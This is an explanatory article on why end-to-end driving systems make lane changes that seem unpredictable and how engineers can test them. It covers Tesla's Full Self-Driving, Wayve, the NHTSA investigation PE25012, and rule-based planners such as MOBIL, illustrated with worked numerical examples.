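# Unpredictable lane changes in end-to-end driving systems and how to test for them

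## How a car decides to change lanes

An end-to-end driving system uses a trained neural network, called a policy, to turn data from a car's cameras and other sensors into a trajectory. A trajectory is the set of positions and speeds planned for the car over the next few seconds. Older driving software divides the work among separate programs and often chooses manoeuvres by rules that people wrote and can read. In an end-to-end system, the choice depends on a vast number of numerical weights learned in training. These cars sometimes change lanes for no reason that anyone on board can see, and their engineers may be unable to explain why.

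Lane changes show the problem clearly because so many of them are optional. A good driver behind a slightly slow lorry on a half-empty motorway has at least two right choices, such as overtaking or staying behind, and might choose differently on different days. At a red light, the only right choice is to stop.

### The stages of a lane change

*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026), written by engineers at the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, lists 21 behaviours that an automated vehicle should be able to demonstrate. Lane changing is one of three that it specifies in full. The engineers offer the list as an illustration, not a standard, but it gives a workable order of events for a lane change.

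In the specification by Shinde and colleagues, a car needs a reason to change lanes, either because its route requires the neighbouring lane or because something blocks the present one. It also needs a gap in the target lane, at a place where the road layout and signs permit a change. The specification sets minimums for two measures of the gap. Time to collision is the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which they are closing. Time gap is the distance divided by the speed of the vehicle behind, which gives the time that vehicle would take to cover the space. At 105 km/h, a speed they use as an example, a two-second time gap is about 58 metres. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, a vehicle ten metres ahead and moving at the same speed passes any time-to-collision test because the two are not closing, but at 105 km/h the time gap is only a third of a second. Both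 minimums rise in rain, in fog and at night.

Before changing lanes, the car matches its speed to the traffic in the target lane. It also signals to give nearby drivers time to make room, and it has to detect their signals. As it moves across, the car limits its lateral acceleration (how hard it pushes its occupants to one side) and how abruptly that acceleration builds up. The lane change is complete when the car is in the centre of the new lane and its lateral acceleration has fallen to a comfortable level.

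Until then the car can still abort the change. According to an older edition of Tesla's *Model S Owner's Manual*, a car that cannot detect the required marking of the target lane returns to its original lane. Aborting is sensible when a marking is lost or a fast car is coming up from behind, but to the driver behind, a justified abort looks much like a pointless wobble.

### Why the car moves, and who asked for it

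A lane change is mandatory when the car needs it to follow its route or get around a blocked lane. It is discretionary when it only makes the drive faster or more comfortable. Both triggers that Shinde and colleagues name are mandatory, but cars on sale also make discretionary changes. According to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's Model 3 manual, the driver's choice of speed profile determines both how fast the car drives and how often it makes "speed-based lane changes". The Model X edition of the chapter also describes a Minimal Lane Changes setting, which reduces lane changes for one drive but keeps those needed to follow the route.

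A mandatory lane change has a deadline, such as the exit or the end of the lane, while a discretionary change has none, and the car loses at most a little time by skipping it. The two are harder to tell apart from the passenger seat, because a system may take a good gap for a mandatory change two kilometres early, when nothing outside yet explains the move.

Lane changes also differ in who starts them. In a driver-requested change, the driver operates the turn signal and the car does the rest. An older edition of Tesla's *Model 3 Owner's Manual* lists the conditions for this: hands on the wheel, markings that permit the change, no vehicle in the blind spot or in the near half of the target lane, a clear camera view and a speed of at least 45 km/h. In a driver-confirmed change, the car suggests the change and waits for the driver to confirm it. Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot worked this way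 when it came out in 2018, and drivers confirmed with the signal stalk. An April 2019 update let owners turn off the confirmation. With it off, the changes were system-initiated, meaning that the car started them without a request or a confirmation. Tesla's current product does this routinely. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, on the company's American site, states that the car "will make lane changes, select forks to follow your navigation route".

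A driver who requests a lane change knows the reason for it and can be surprised only by how the car carries it out. A driver who confirms a change has had the chance to refuse it. In a system-initiated change, the driver's first notice may be the blinking signal or the turning wheel, so inexplicable lane changes are mostly of this kind.

Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system on the scale of the engineering society SAE International, which means that the software steers and controls speed while a human supervises. TechSpot notes that the human remains responsible for the vehicle at all times, which includes these lane changes. Supervising the car depends on anticipating what it will do, because a driver who cannot guess that it is about to move left has very little time to stop it.

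### Modular and end-to-end designs

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), a University of Sydney preprint broadly favourable to Tesla's approach, describes the two main ways to build driving software. One is a modular system, whose components run in sequence. Perception software turns sensor data into a set of detected objects with positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where each object will be over the next several seconds. A planner uses those forecasts to pick a safe and comfortable trajectory, and a controller converts it into steering, throttle and braking.

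The planner may be rule-based, choosing by written conditions and cost formulas, or it may include learned parts. In either case, engineers can read what passes from one module to the next. After an odd lane change, they can check whether the perception module detected a car that was not there, the prediction module forecast that a neighbouring car would cut in, or the planner chose poorly despite good information. The drawbacks, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, are that nobody can write rules for every rare situation and that many modular systems rely on expensive sensors and on detailed maps that need constant upkeep.

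End-to-end design treats driving as a single optimisation problem. During training, a measure of the error in the final output passes back through every layer of the network to the raw sensor input, and each weight shifts slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The network forms whatever internal representations help it produce the output, without being instructed to find the cars first and then forecast their paths. A 2016 NVIDIA network learned in this way to steer from camera images alone, though only on fairly simple roads. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one network running from the cameras to the controls. Tesla has not published the network, so outsiders largely cannot verify that description.

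A pure end-to-end policy need not contain a separate command for changing lanes. It outputs a trajectory, and an observer calls it a lane change if the trajectory bends into the next lane. The policy also updates the trajectory several times a second. Nebot and Berrio Perez put the cycle of Tesla's system at 36 Hz, or one new view of the surroundings about every 28 milliseconds. If each view yields a new plan, a five-second lane change results from about 180 plans. The stages that the Torc engineers list still occur on the road, but the software no longer has to carry them out as separate steps that someone could inspect.

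Many systems sold as end-to-end are not purely so. One common version keeps recognisable parts for perception, prediction and planning but trains them together. Others produce intermediate outputs alongside the trajectory, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that Tesla's newest display shows the driver a generated video of the surroundings, with arrows for the turns the car intends to take, and that the company says the driving network itself produces the video. Such outputs can help an engineer see what the network registered, but they do not identify which part of it led to the lane change.

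NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz add a rule-based safety check. In the design that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, a classical software stack runs beside the learned policy while an evaluator tracks confidence in real time. When confidence drops, the classical stack takes control. In such a car, either the learned policy or the classical stack could start a lane change or suddenly end one.

### How a policy learns, and how it gets its route

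Training usually starts with imitation learning, in which the policy learns from recordings of human driving. For each moment, the recording supplies the sensor data and what the driver did next, and training adjusts the network until its output is close to the driver's action. Nebot and Berrio Perez credit this stage with the natural feel of end-to-end cars, which pick up unwritten habits of merging and giving way. They also point out that it is weak in rare situations, where examples are few and people react inconsistently. Even in ordinary lane changes, the recording doesn't include the driver's reason, so someone who moved left out of impatience may leave much the same data as someone who had noticed brake lights far ahead.

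Reinforcement learning trains a policy with rewards instead of examples. The policy acts, often in simulation, and is rewarded for outcomes its designers want, which makes the behaviour that led to them more likely. Nebot and Berrio Perez mention rewards for larger safety margins, smoother driving and fewer human interventions. They think this stage could make a policy drive better than humans, though this is more a hope than a finding, and they name reward design, simulator fidelity and the cost of computing as obstacles. Reward design directly affects lane changes, because rewarding progress along the route favours overtaking, while penalising sideways acceleration favours staying in the lane.

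Neither method gives the car its occupants' destination, so the policy also takes navigation data as input. The driver enters a destination, the navigation system computes a route, and the policy receives that route in some form together with the sensor data. The route makes many lane changes mandatory, but given a right turn in 400 metres, the policy may still have to work out which lane to be in and when to get there. Among the limitations reported for Tesla's system, Nebot and Berrio Perez list late preparation for turns that need several lane changes, and inconsistent early choice of lane, particularly in countries that drive on the left.

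### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In an open-loop test, developers run the policy on a recording and compare its plan with what the human driver did. Whatever the policy plans, the next frame shows the road from where the human drove. These tests take few resources, and developers can repeat them over enormous amounts of fleet data. Before a release, developers may run a new version on fleet recordings and rank its trajectories for safety and comfort, as Nebot and Berrio Perez describe. This check is open-loop because the new version never steers the car.

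In a closed-loop test, the policy drives in a simulator or on a road, and its actions affect what happens next. If the car drifts towards the lane line, the line appears closer in the next image. If it cuts into a small gap, the driver behind has to brake, provided the simulator models that driver properly. NVIDIA uses a generative model called Cosmos to produce scenarios for these tests.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree badly about a lane change. Suppose the recorded driver sat behind a lorry for eight seconds before overtaking, while the policy would have overtaken at once. Open-loop scoring counts this as a large error, although the early change may have been safe. Conversely, a policy whose plans switch rapidly between staying in lane and changing lanes could match the recording well on average but still wander over the line when it controls the car.

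### The systems on the road in late 2026

Tesla began sending version 15 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to the first American customers in November 2026, and chief executive Elon Musk announced a wide release for December. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* reports that the company describes the release as an upgrade to every part of its "end-to-end driving network" and that the driver must still watch the road. The system therefore remains at Level 2. In Europe it is called Tesla Assisted Driving (Teslarati, *Tesla Assisted Driving (TAD) lands approval in Italy, its 12th EU country*, 2026).

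Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, develops an end-to-end driving policy for other firms' vehicles. On 3 September 2026, Wayve and Uber opened a service in London with Ford Mustang Mach-E cars (Wayve, 2026). Each car has a human supervisor behind the wheel and a screen that shows passengers the planned path. The companies have safety authorisation for 15 supervised vehicles and cannot say when the cars will drive without a supervisor, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. In a demonstration two days before the launch, the supervisor briefly took back control at a junction near Big Ben. Private cars with Wayve's software are due from Nissan in its 2027 financial year and from Stellantis in 2028.

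By July 2026, 70.5 per cent of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 driver-assistance functions and 34.2 per cent had navigation-guided assistance, according to an industry ministry official cited in Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* (2026). In December 2025 the ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 models, which drive themselves under set conditions and need a human to take over on request. People's Daily Online's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026) reports that a fleet of one of them, BAIC's Arcfox AlphaS, had covered more than 150,000 km by mid-October 2026. The carmaker Xpeng has begun to carry passengers in robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. It claims Level 4 for them, which means they need no human driver within their approved area. The ministry's figures don't distinguish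 between system designs, so they don't show how many of the Chinese cars that change lanes by themselves use an end-to-end policy.

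## What makes a lane change unpredictable

The word "unpredictable" covers at least six properties of a lane change, and each needs its own kind of evidence. For example, a driver may mean that the car moved without warning, while an engineer may mean that two simulator runs of the same scene ended in different lanes. A car can have either fault without the other.

| Property | A lane change has it if | Evidence that would show it |
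|---|---|---|
| Unexpected | the driver or another road user did not foresee it | what that person could see or hear beforehand, and for how long |
| Unexplained | nobody can find the reason for it | logs, replays and experiments on the policy |
| Unnecessary | it served neither the route nor progress | the route and the traffic in both lanes |
| Unstable | the plan reverses | the sequence of plans during one manoeuvre |
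| Non-repeatable | the same scene gives different decisions | repeated runs of that scene |
| Unsafe | it creates a serious risk of a collision | gaps, speeds and the reactions of other drivers |

The same lane change can be unexpected to the driver behind but not to the driver inside the car. A lane change that is unexplained today may be explained next week, if engineers find the reason for it. The other four properties don't depend on what anyone foresees or understands.

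Instability and non-repeatability are easy to confuse because both look like indecision. When a plan is unstable, the car starts to move left, comes back and perhaps starts again within a few seconds. A non-repeatable decision differs between runs of the same scene, so the car may move left without hesitation in one run and stay in its lane in another. Behaviour can be both unstable and repeatable if the car wavers in the same way every time it meets a certain scene.

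Repeatability is also hard for a driver to judge, because no scene on a public road recurs exactly. The light, the traffic and the car's own position always differ a little. If a car took different lanes at the same junction on Monday and Tuesday, the same policy may have been responding to two different scenes. In a simulator, engineers can restore the scene exactly and check whether the car takes the same lane again.

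### Cases that separate the properties

A car that moves over early for a distant exit may surprise its passengers, even though the route requires the change and an engineer could explain it from the logs. The early change can also be safer than a late one if the gap is large. A message on the display could remove the surprise without changing how the car drives.

A lane change can be unnecessary and still have a clear explanation. Suppose a car leaves its lane because its map wrongly shows the lane ending in 300 metres. The change served no purpose, but anyone who compares the map with the road will find the cause. In principle, a car can also make a necessary lane change for an unrelated reason. Suppose it moves right in time for its exit, but experiments later show that the policy was following the lorry in front and would have moved without any exit ahead. Nobody on board would have noticed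 anything odd, yet the same policy might follow the next lorry away from its route.

Some lane changes look unnecessary and have no discoverable reason, but do no harm because nobody is nearby to hit. For example, a car on an empty motorway moves from the right lane to the middle and stays there. Engineers who replay the recording find no exit, obstacle or other reason for the move.

Reversals need similar care, because a raw count would include justified aborts as well as faults. Training a policy to commit more firmly would reduce reversals, but the car might then complete some lane changes it should have abandoned.

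A policy can be repeatable and still drive badly. For example, one that always accepts a half-second time gap leaves about 15 metres to the vehicle behind at 105 km/h. Variation between runs isn't necessarily a fault either, because a policy that overtakes a slow lorry in one run and stays behind it in the next may be right both times.

### What drivers report

Owners' accounts usually combine several of these properties. InsideEVs' *Woman Says Her Tesla Always Cuts Off People In Full Self-Drive Mode* describes a TikTok clip in which a Tesla owner complains about needless cut-ins. She says that when the road ahead is clear and a car is to her right, perhaps a little behind, the Tesla moves into that car's lane, and she doesn't know why.

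She describes a lane change that is unexplained and apparently unnecessary. Whether it is unsafe depends on the gap, but she gives no distances and says only that it looks as if she has cut the other driver off. She says her car does this constantly, so she has learned to expect cut-ins, but she can't tell when the next one will come, which a supervising driver needs to know.

Other owners replied with different complaints. One said the car stays in the lane farthest from where it needs to be, then changes at the last minute. The change is necessary and the reason for it is obvious, but it comes uncomfortably late. Another said the car's routine lane changes "make me look erratic".

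A smaller group of commenters said they had seen no unpredictable moves. Several pointed out that the clip did not identify the software version, and owners running version 12 or 14 often said their cars rarely did anything abrupt. These accounts can all be true because the owners drove different versions on different roads. InsideEVs also suggests that the system may move towards a coming turn far earlier than a human would, or pick the lane it rates as faster. If so, some changes that owners consider pointless are only early. The article includes no logs from the cars, so readers cannot tell which ones.

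Comments on a viral complaint illustrate what an odd lane change is like from inside the car, but they are no basis for estimating how many such changes there are, because the people who comment are not a random sample of owners.

### The American investigation

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that investigates vehicle defects, opened investigation PE25012 into more dangerous behaviour by the same product on 7 October 2025. The investigation covers every Tesla equipped with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or its earlier "Beta" version, an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. It concerns manoeuvres that break traffic law, chiefly driving through red lights and entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic.

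NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that opened the investigation, lists 58 incidents. Forty-four came from drivers' complaints and the rest from media reports and from crash reports that manufacturers must file under a standing federal order. Fourteen of the incidents were crashes. Ten incidents caused a total of 23 injuries, and nobody died.

The agency had 2 crash reports, 18 complaints and 2 media reports about opposing lanes and wrong-way driving. It introduces this group as lane changes into an opposing lane, but the reports describe a wider range of errors. Cars allegedly entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed a double yellow line while going straight, or tried to turn into a road the wrong way despite the signs. Turning too wide and ending up on the wrong side is a different mistake from pulling out of a lane on a straight road. The document doesn't give separate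 counts for these errors.

Another 4 crash reports, 6 complaints and 1 media report concern cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane. In these cases, the fault may have been that the car failed to change lanes. Some complaints allege more than one kind of violation, so NHTSA warns against adding the groups together.

Because the system is Level 2, its safety depends partly on the driver's ability to step in. The agency therefore asks whether some of the system's actions "forestall the driver's supervision when they are unexpectedly performed". Even an attentive driver may not have time to intervene. Some of the reported changes into opposing lanes appeared to give drivers little notice or chance to react, and some complainants said the car gave no warning.

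The same document describes a real case of dangerous behaviour, though at red lights rather than in lane changes. Several incidents took place at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority, investigators concluded that the problem there might be repeatable, which gave them a specific location to examine but did not make the intersection safer. NHTSA says Tesla has since taken action there.

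When NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions on 3 December 2025, it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Complaints had risen from 44 to 62 in eight weeks, though news of the investigation may have prompted some of the new ones. Press coverage made the growth look smaller by comparing the 62 complaints with the original 58 incidents, which included crash and media reports.

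Several of the questions correspond to properties in the table. For every crash, NHTSA asks for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and shows the system's planned movement, target lane, turn signals and warnings, along with the driver's steering and braking. This timeline could show whether the driver had notice of the manoeuvre, and might also show whether the plan reversed. The agency also asks how consistently the system obeys traffic law, which relates to repeatability, and asks Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

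Tesla originally had until 19 January 2026 to reply, but the agency extended the deadline to 23 February (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*).

The case, PE25012, appears to be still open in December 2026, as news coverage up to 4 December had reported no upgrade, closure or recall. It began as a preliminary evaluation, in which the agency looks into whether a defect might exist. The next stage is an engineering analysis, and Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that an upgrade to it means the agency has found enough to suggest a real and significant problem. In March 2026 the agency upgraded a separate investigation, into how the system copes with poor visibility, and the news site Electrek then listed PE25012 as a separate case still under way. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million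 recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash that October, also lists it separately and gives no outcome. On 4 December the agency closed an unrelated Tesla petition about sudden acceleration, as ABC Money's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Acceleration Petition on 2.2m Cars* (2026) describes.

### What complaints can establish

Eighteen complaints about opposing lanes are good evidence that such errors happen, but they don't show how often. Dividing 18 by 2.9 million vehicles would give a meaningless rate, because many of those cars may seldom use the system and many drivers who experience an error never report it. A sound rate would require the distance driven with the system engaged, which NHTSA has asked Tesla to provide by month. That rate would still need a comparison, such as how often human drivers make the same error on the same kinds of road.

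A complaint may also be wrong about what was controlling the car. Digital Trends covers an October 2026 crash in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car on a closed motorway in California. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. Investigators could settle such a question with the car's data logs, but usually not with a written complaint.

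The number of complaints is also a poor guide to danger. In February 2022, NHTSA opened a case on Teslas that braked for no visible reason, with 354 complaints and no reported crashes (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2022). By the time the agency closed the case on 29 June 2026, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", the file listed 1,182 reports (NHTSA, *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers*, 2026). That was about 19 times the number of complaints in the December letter on traffic violations.

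### From unpredictable to unsafe

The braking case challenges the common argument that an unpredictable manoeuvre must be unsafe. Applied to lane changes, the argument is that a driver who doesn't foresee a change can't correct it in time, and an uncorrected change puts people in danger, so any change the driver didn't foresee is unsafe.

Calling a lane change "unpredictable" doesn't establish that the driver failed to foresee it, though sometimes that is true. If the car signals for three seconds, the driver may see the change coming even when an engineer can't explain it. A non-repeatable decision may also come with plenty of notice. The argument depends on the change being unexpected, and evidence that it was unexplained or unnecessary doesn't establish that.

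Whether a surprised driver can correct a lane change depends on how much time they have. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide is driving in the centre of a lane 3.5 metres wide, so that its side is 0.8 metres from the line. If the lane change takes five seconds and follows a smooth curve, after *t* seconds the car has moved sideways by 1.75 × (1 − cos(π*t*/5)) metres, and it reaches the line after about 1.6 seconds. A driver who notices the movement only once the car has drifted 20 centimetres has about 0.8 seconds left to decide and steer back before the car reaches the line. Three seconds of signalling beforehand would give the driver much more time, provided that they noticed the signal.

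Whether a surprising lane change defeats the driver's supervision depends largely on how far the car can move before it is in danger. On an empty motorway, the driver can correct the change even after it is complete. Beside oncoming traffic, it may be too late to correct once the car has crossed the line, since two cars each travelling at 80 km/h approach each other at 44 metres per second.

The claim that an uncorrected change puts people in danger is the weakest part of the argument, as the braking investigation shows. Drivers reported sudden slowing at higher speeds with nothing ahead in their lane, which is clearly unexpected. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case because the braking did not alter the car's position in its lane or shorten the distance to the following vehicle enough to lead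 to a collision. Reports had also fallen after software updates in early 2022, to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first part of 2026.

This reasoning applies less well to lane changes, because a lane change moves the car sideways, often into a space that another driver is about to use. NHTSA also stated that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect. The case shows that a manoeuvre can be unexpected without being shown to be highly hazardous, but it isn't evidence that the same is true of unexpected lane changes.

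The risk of harm from surprising lane changes is the chance that a change surprises the driver, multiplied by the chance that the surprised driver fails to correct it in time, multiplied by the chance that the uncorrected change ends in a collision. As an invented example, suppose that 1 change in 100 surprises the driver and half of those go uncorrected, whether the change is on a quiet motorway or into oncoming traffic. If 1 in 10,000 uncorrected changes on the motorway ends in a collision, the overall risk is 1 in 2 million. If 1 in 10 uncorrected changes into oncoming traffic ends in a collision, the risk is 1 in 2,000.

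The calculation leaves out two ways surprise itself can do harm. A startled driver may wrench the wheel during a lane change that would have been harmless, and the driver behind may brake hard for a car whose move made no sense. The calculation also leaves out dangerous lane changes that surprise nobody, such as a cut-in that the driver sees coming and fails to stop.

Unpredictability also worries engineers because, if they can't explain a lane change, they can't easily tell whether the policy would make the same move with a motorcycle alongside. They can still measure its behaviour by recording the gap at every lane change over thousands of kilometres and counting how many were too small. But those measurements apply to conditions like the ones in the test, and an explanation could help engineers judge how the policy would behave in others.

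Such testing takes more runs when a policy's behaviour is not repeatable. Suppose a policy makes an unsafe lane change in 1 of every 50 runs of a scene. A single run has a 98 per cent chance of missing the fault, and ten runs still have an 82 per cent chance. Engineers would need 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. With a perfectly repeatable policy, one run would show what happens in that exact scene, though not in one where the next car is two metres closer.

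## How a rule-based planner chooses a lane

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner et al., 2026) describes the behaviour of rule-based planners as "predictable and explainable". An engineer with the car's logs can trace a lane change back to a line of code. But to a driver, who doesn't have the logs, the car may seem to change lanes at arbitrary moments even when it follows its rules perfectly.

### State machines and cost functions

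A state machine is a list of states with written conditions for moving from one to another. A simple one for lane changes might have four states. In the "keep lane" state, the car follows the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle is more than 15 km/h slower than the driver's set speed, the car enters "prepare", where it signals and matches its speed to traffic in the next lane. It enters "change" once the gap is large enough and the lane markings permit crossing. If the gap closes too soon, it enters "abort" and steers back into its original lane. Engineers could build such a machine almost directly from the trigger, entry and exit conditions that Shinde and colleagues list.

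Rule-based planners often have different rules for different reasons to change lanes. Slides by Erdmann of the German Aerospace Center describe four sets of rules in the traffic simulator SUMO. Strategic changes follow the route, cooperative ones let another vehicle in, tactical ones gain speed, and regulatory ones clear the overtaking lane. PTV Group's *How the Automatic Lane Change (ALC) Decision Model works* describes a model for voluntary changes only, which leaves mandatory ones to other rules. Designers then have to decide which rule takes priority when two conflict, for example when the car needs to move right for an exit but could move left to pass a slow lorry.

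A cost-based planner generates many candidate trajectories, assigns each a cost and follows the one with the lowest cost, so it needs no separate rule for overtaking lorries. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tests a common version called a lattice planner. The planner draws smooth curves that end at various distances to the left and right of a reference path, with various durations and final speeds, and adds candidates for stopping and for following the vehicle ahead. It discards candidates that would hit something. For each of the rest, it adds up costs for discomfort, unsuitable speed, distance from the path, closeness to other vehicles and leaving the drivable area. With costs like these, a car changes lanes whenever a curve into the next lane has the lowest total cost.

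### The MOBIL rule

In 2007, Arne Kesting, Martin Treiber and Dirk Helbing published MOBIL ("minimising overall braking induced by lane changes"), the best-known written rule for lane changes. They designed it for simulated traffic, and it is still used in the highway driving model in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026).

MOBIL compares lanes by how strongly vehicles could accelerate in them, so it needs a formula for acceleration. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). With its adjustable exponent set to 4, a common choice, the formula is:

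acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*d*/*s*)²]

Here *v* is the vehicle's speed, *v*₀ its desired speed, *a* its maximum acceleration and *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead. The desired gap, *d*, is *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v*/(2√(*ab*)), where *s*₀ is a minimum distance, *T* a desired time gap, Δ*v* the speed at which the vehicle is closing on the one ahead, and *b* a comfortable rate of braking. On an empty road, the last term of the main formula is zero, and the vehicle speeds up until it reaches *v*₀. Close behind a slower vehicle, that term is large enough to make the acceleration negative.

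For each possible lane change, the planner applies the formula to three vehicles, once as if the car stayed and once as if it had moved. They are the car itself, the vehicle that would end up behind it (the new follower) and the vehicle behind it now (the old follower). The car moves only if it meets two conditions. Its move must not force the new follower to brake harder than a safe limit, for which 4 m/s² is a typical value. There must also be enough to gain:

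own gain + *p* × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

A driver's gain is their acceleration after the lane change minus their acceleration before it. The politeness factor *p* sets how much weight the other two drivers' gains receive.

| Vehicle | Acceleration if the car stays (m/s²) | Acceleration if it moves (m/s²) | Gain (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car itself | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
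| New follower | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Old follower | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With a politeness factor of 0.5, the total gain in this example is 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.7 + 0.3) = 0.6 m/s². That exceeds a threshold of 0.2, and the new follower brakes at only 0.4 m/s², so the car changes lanes. With a politeness factor of zero, the total would be 0.8. According to Treiber and Kesting, most other lane-changing models correspond to this case. With a factor of 1.5, the total would equal the threshold of 0.2 but not exceed it, so the car would stay in its lane.

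The rule forbids any lane change that would make the new follower brake at more than 4 m/s², however large the total gain. Suppose the car could gain 3 m/s² by moving out from behind a braking lorry, while the new follower's acceleration would go from 0.3 to −4.5 m/s² and the old follower would again gain 0.3. The total is 0.75, well above the threshold, but the new follower would have to brake too hard, so the rule forbids the change.

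Politeness can also produce lane changes that puzzle a passenger. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* explains that it lets a "pushy" driver cause a slower driver ahead to move over. If changing lanes reduces the car's own acceleration by 0.2 m/s², raises the old follower's by 1.0 m/s² and leaves the new follower's unchanged, then with a politeness factor of 0.5 the total is −0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.3 m/s², so the car moves. A passenger looking forward sees the car leave a good lane for a slower one, but doesn't see the follower it moved over for.

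Where drivers must keep right, Treiber and Kesting add a bias to the threshold. With a bias of 0.2, the car needs a total above 0.4 to move left but only above zero to move right.

### How small errors flip the decision

MOBIL gives a yes-or-no answer even when the decision is close. In the example above, if the car's acceleration in the new lane were close to 0.6 m/s² instead of 1.0, a small difference in the planner's estimate could change the decision. An estimate of 0.55 gives a total of 0.15, so the car stays, while an estimate of 0.65 gives a total of 0.25, so the car moves.

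A sensor error of less than 1 km/h can cause that difference and so decide whether the car changes lanes. Suppose the car is travelling at 90 km/h with a desired speed of 120 km/h, and the next vehicle in the new lane is 63.8 metres ahead, also at 90 km/h. With *a* and *b* both 2 m/s², a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a minimum distance of 2 metres, the IDM gives an acceleration of 0.60 m/s². If the sensors measure that vehicle's speed as 0.2 m/s too low, the result falls to 0.55 m/s², and if they measure it as 0.2 m/s too high, the result rises to 0.65 m/s².

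The threshold already keeps the car from moving straight back after a lane change unless traffic changes enough. If the car changed lanes for a gain of 0.25 m/s², moving straight back would bring −0.25 m/s², because all three gains reverse. The car returns only for a gain above 0.2 m/s², so changes in traffic would first have to raise the gain from returning by more than 0.45 m/s². Lecture notes from Mustansiriyah University (2023) explain that, without such a threshold, a driver model would keep reversing decisions it had just made, which could lead to "frantic lane-changing actions".

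A threshold does less to steady the decision before the car has crossed the line. If the planner repeats the calculation ten times a second and the estimates vary between 0.55 and 0.65, the decision alternates between changing lanes and staying, and the turn signal may go on and off. A switching margin prevents this by requiring a lower total to continue a change than to start one. The car might start a change when the total exceeds 0.2 and cancel it only when the total falls below zero, so totals of 0.15 and 0.25 would both let a started change continue. The margin should apply only to the gain, because the car must still be able to abort at once if a fast vehicle appears behind.

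In stop-and-go traffic, each lane may really be faster in turn, by more than any sensible margin, so the planner can reverse its choice even without noise. A minimum time in lane limits how often this happens. If the car must stay for 20 seconds after each change, it can make at most three changes a minute. The rule needs exceptions for exits, blocked lanes and emergencies, and it sometimes keeps the car behind a lorry that it has good reason to pass.

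Planners can also wait for evidence to build up before proposing a lane change. Schmidt, Wissing and colleagues (2021), in *A probabilistic model for discretionary lane change proposals in highway driving situations*, built such a module with the car-parts maker ZF. They point out that traffic simulations use noise-free data, which makes planning a lane change much easier than in a real car. Their module calculates a utility for moving left, between 0 and 1, mainly from the probability that the vehicle ahead and the left lane are slower than the desired speed. It proposes a lane change when the average utility over the last 36 time steps reaches 0.30. If the errors at each step are independent, averaging over 36 steps cuts their spread to a sixth, but it doesn't correct a sensor that always reads too low.

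The module also keeps a running total to detect mild but lasting dissatisfaction. At each step it adds the utility and subtracts 0.03, and it proposes a change when the total reaches 17.37. A steady utility of 0.2 never meets the 0.30 threshold for the average, but it brings the running total to 17.37 in about 100 steps. The subtraction gradually removes the effect of a brief slowdown, such as one after another driver cuts in. SUMO's tactical rule similarly adds up the expected gain in speed until the total reaches a threshold.

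This steadies the car but makes it harder for the driver to anticipate. After following a slightly slow lorry for a long time, the car pulls out when nothing on the road has changed, because its decision depends on a number the driver cannot see. Schmidt and colleagues tuned the module to eleven drivers in a simulator, who pressed a button when they wanted to change lanes. The drivers' timing varied widely. On a recorded drive in a ZF test car, the module proposed moving left about seven seconds before the human driver signalled. The researchers considered the earlier timing appropriate, but it might well have surprised a driver whose car acted on it.

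### Readable rules, uncertain results

A planner whose rules are all written by hand may still get its picture of the road from a neural network. Look demonstrates this with UniAD, an end-to-end model with learned modules for perception, forecasting and planning. He kept the perception module and replaced only the planner, using sixteen textbook planners in its place. In most of them, a path search plans a route around a parked car. If the network detects a stopped car in the centre of the lane and aligned with it, the search leaves that car to a later stage, because it may only be waiting in traffic. A small error in the network's estimate of the stopped car's heading can therefore change the path, even though the planner's code stays the same.

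The weights in a cost function also interact, so adjusting one to improve comfort can change which lane the car chooses. Le Large and colleagues score trajectories partly by a weighted average of time to collision (weight 7), progress (5) and comfort (2). Suppose staying in lane scores 1.0 for time to collision, 0.6 for progress and 1.0 for comfort, while changing lanes scores 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Changing lanes then scores higher overall, at 0.871 to 0.857. If an engineer raises the comfort weight to 4, perhaps to soften the braking, staying scores higher, at 0.875 to 0.863, even though no rule about lanes has changed.

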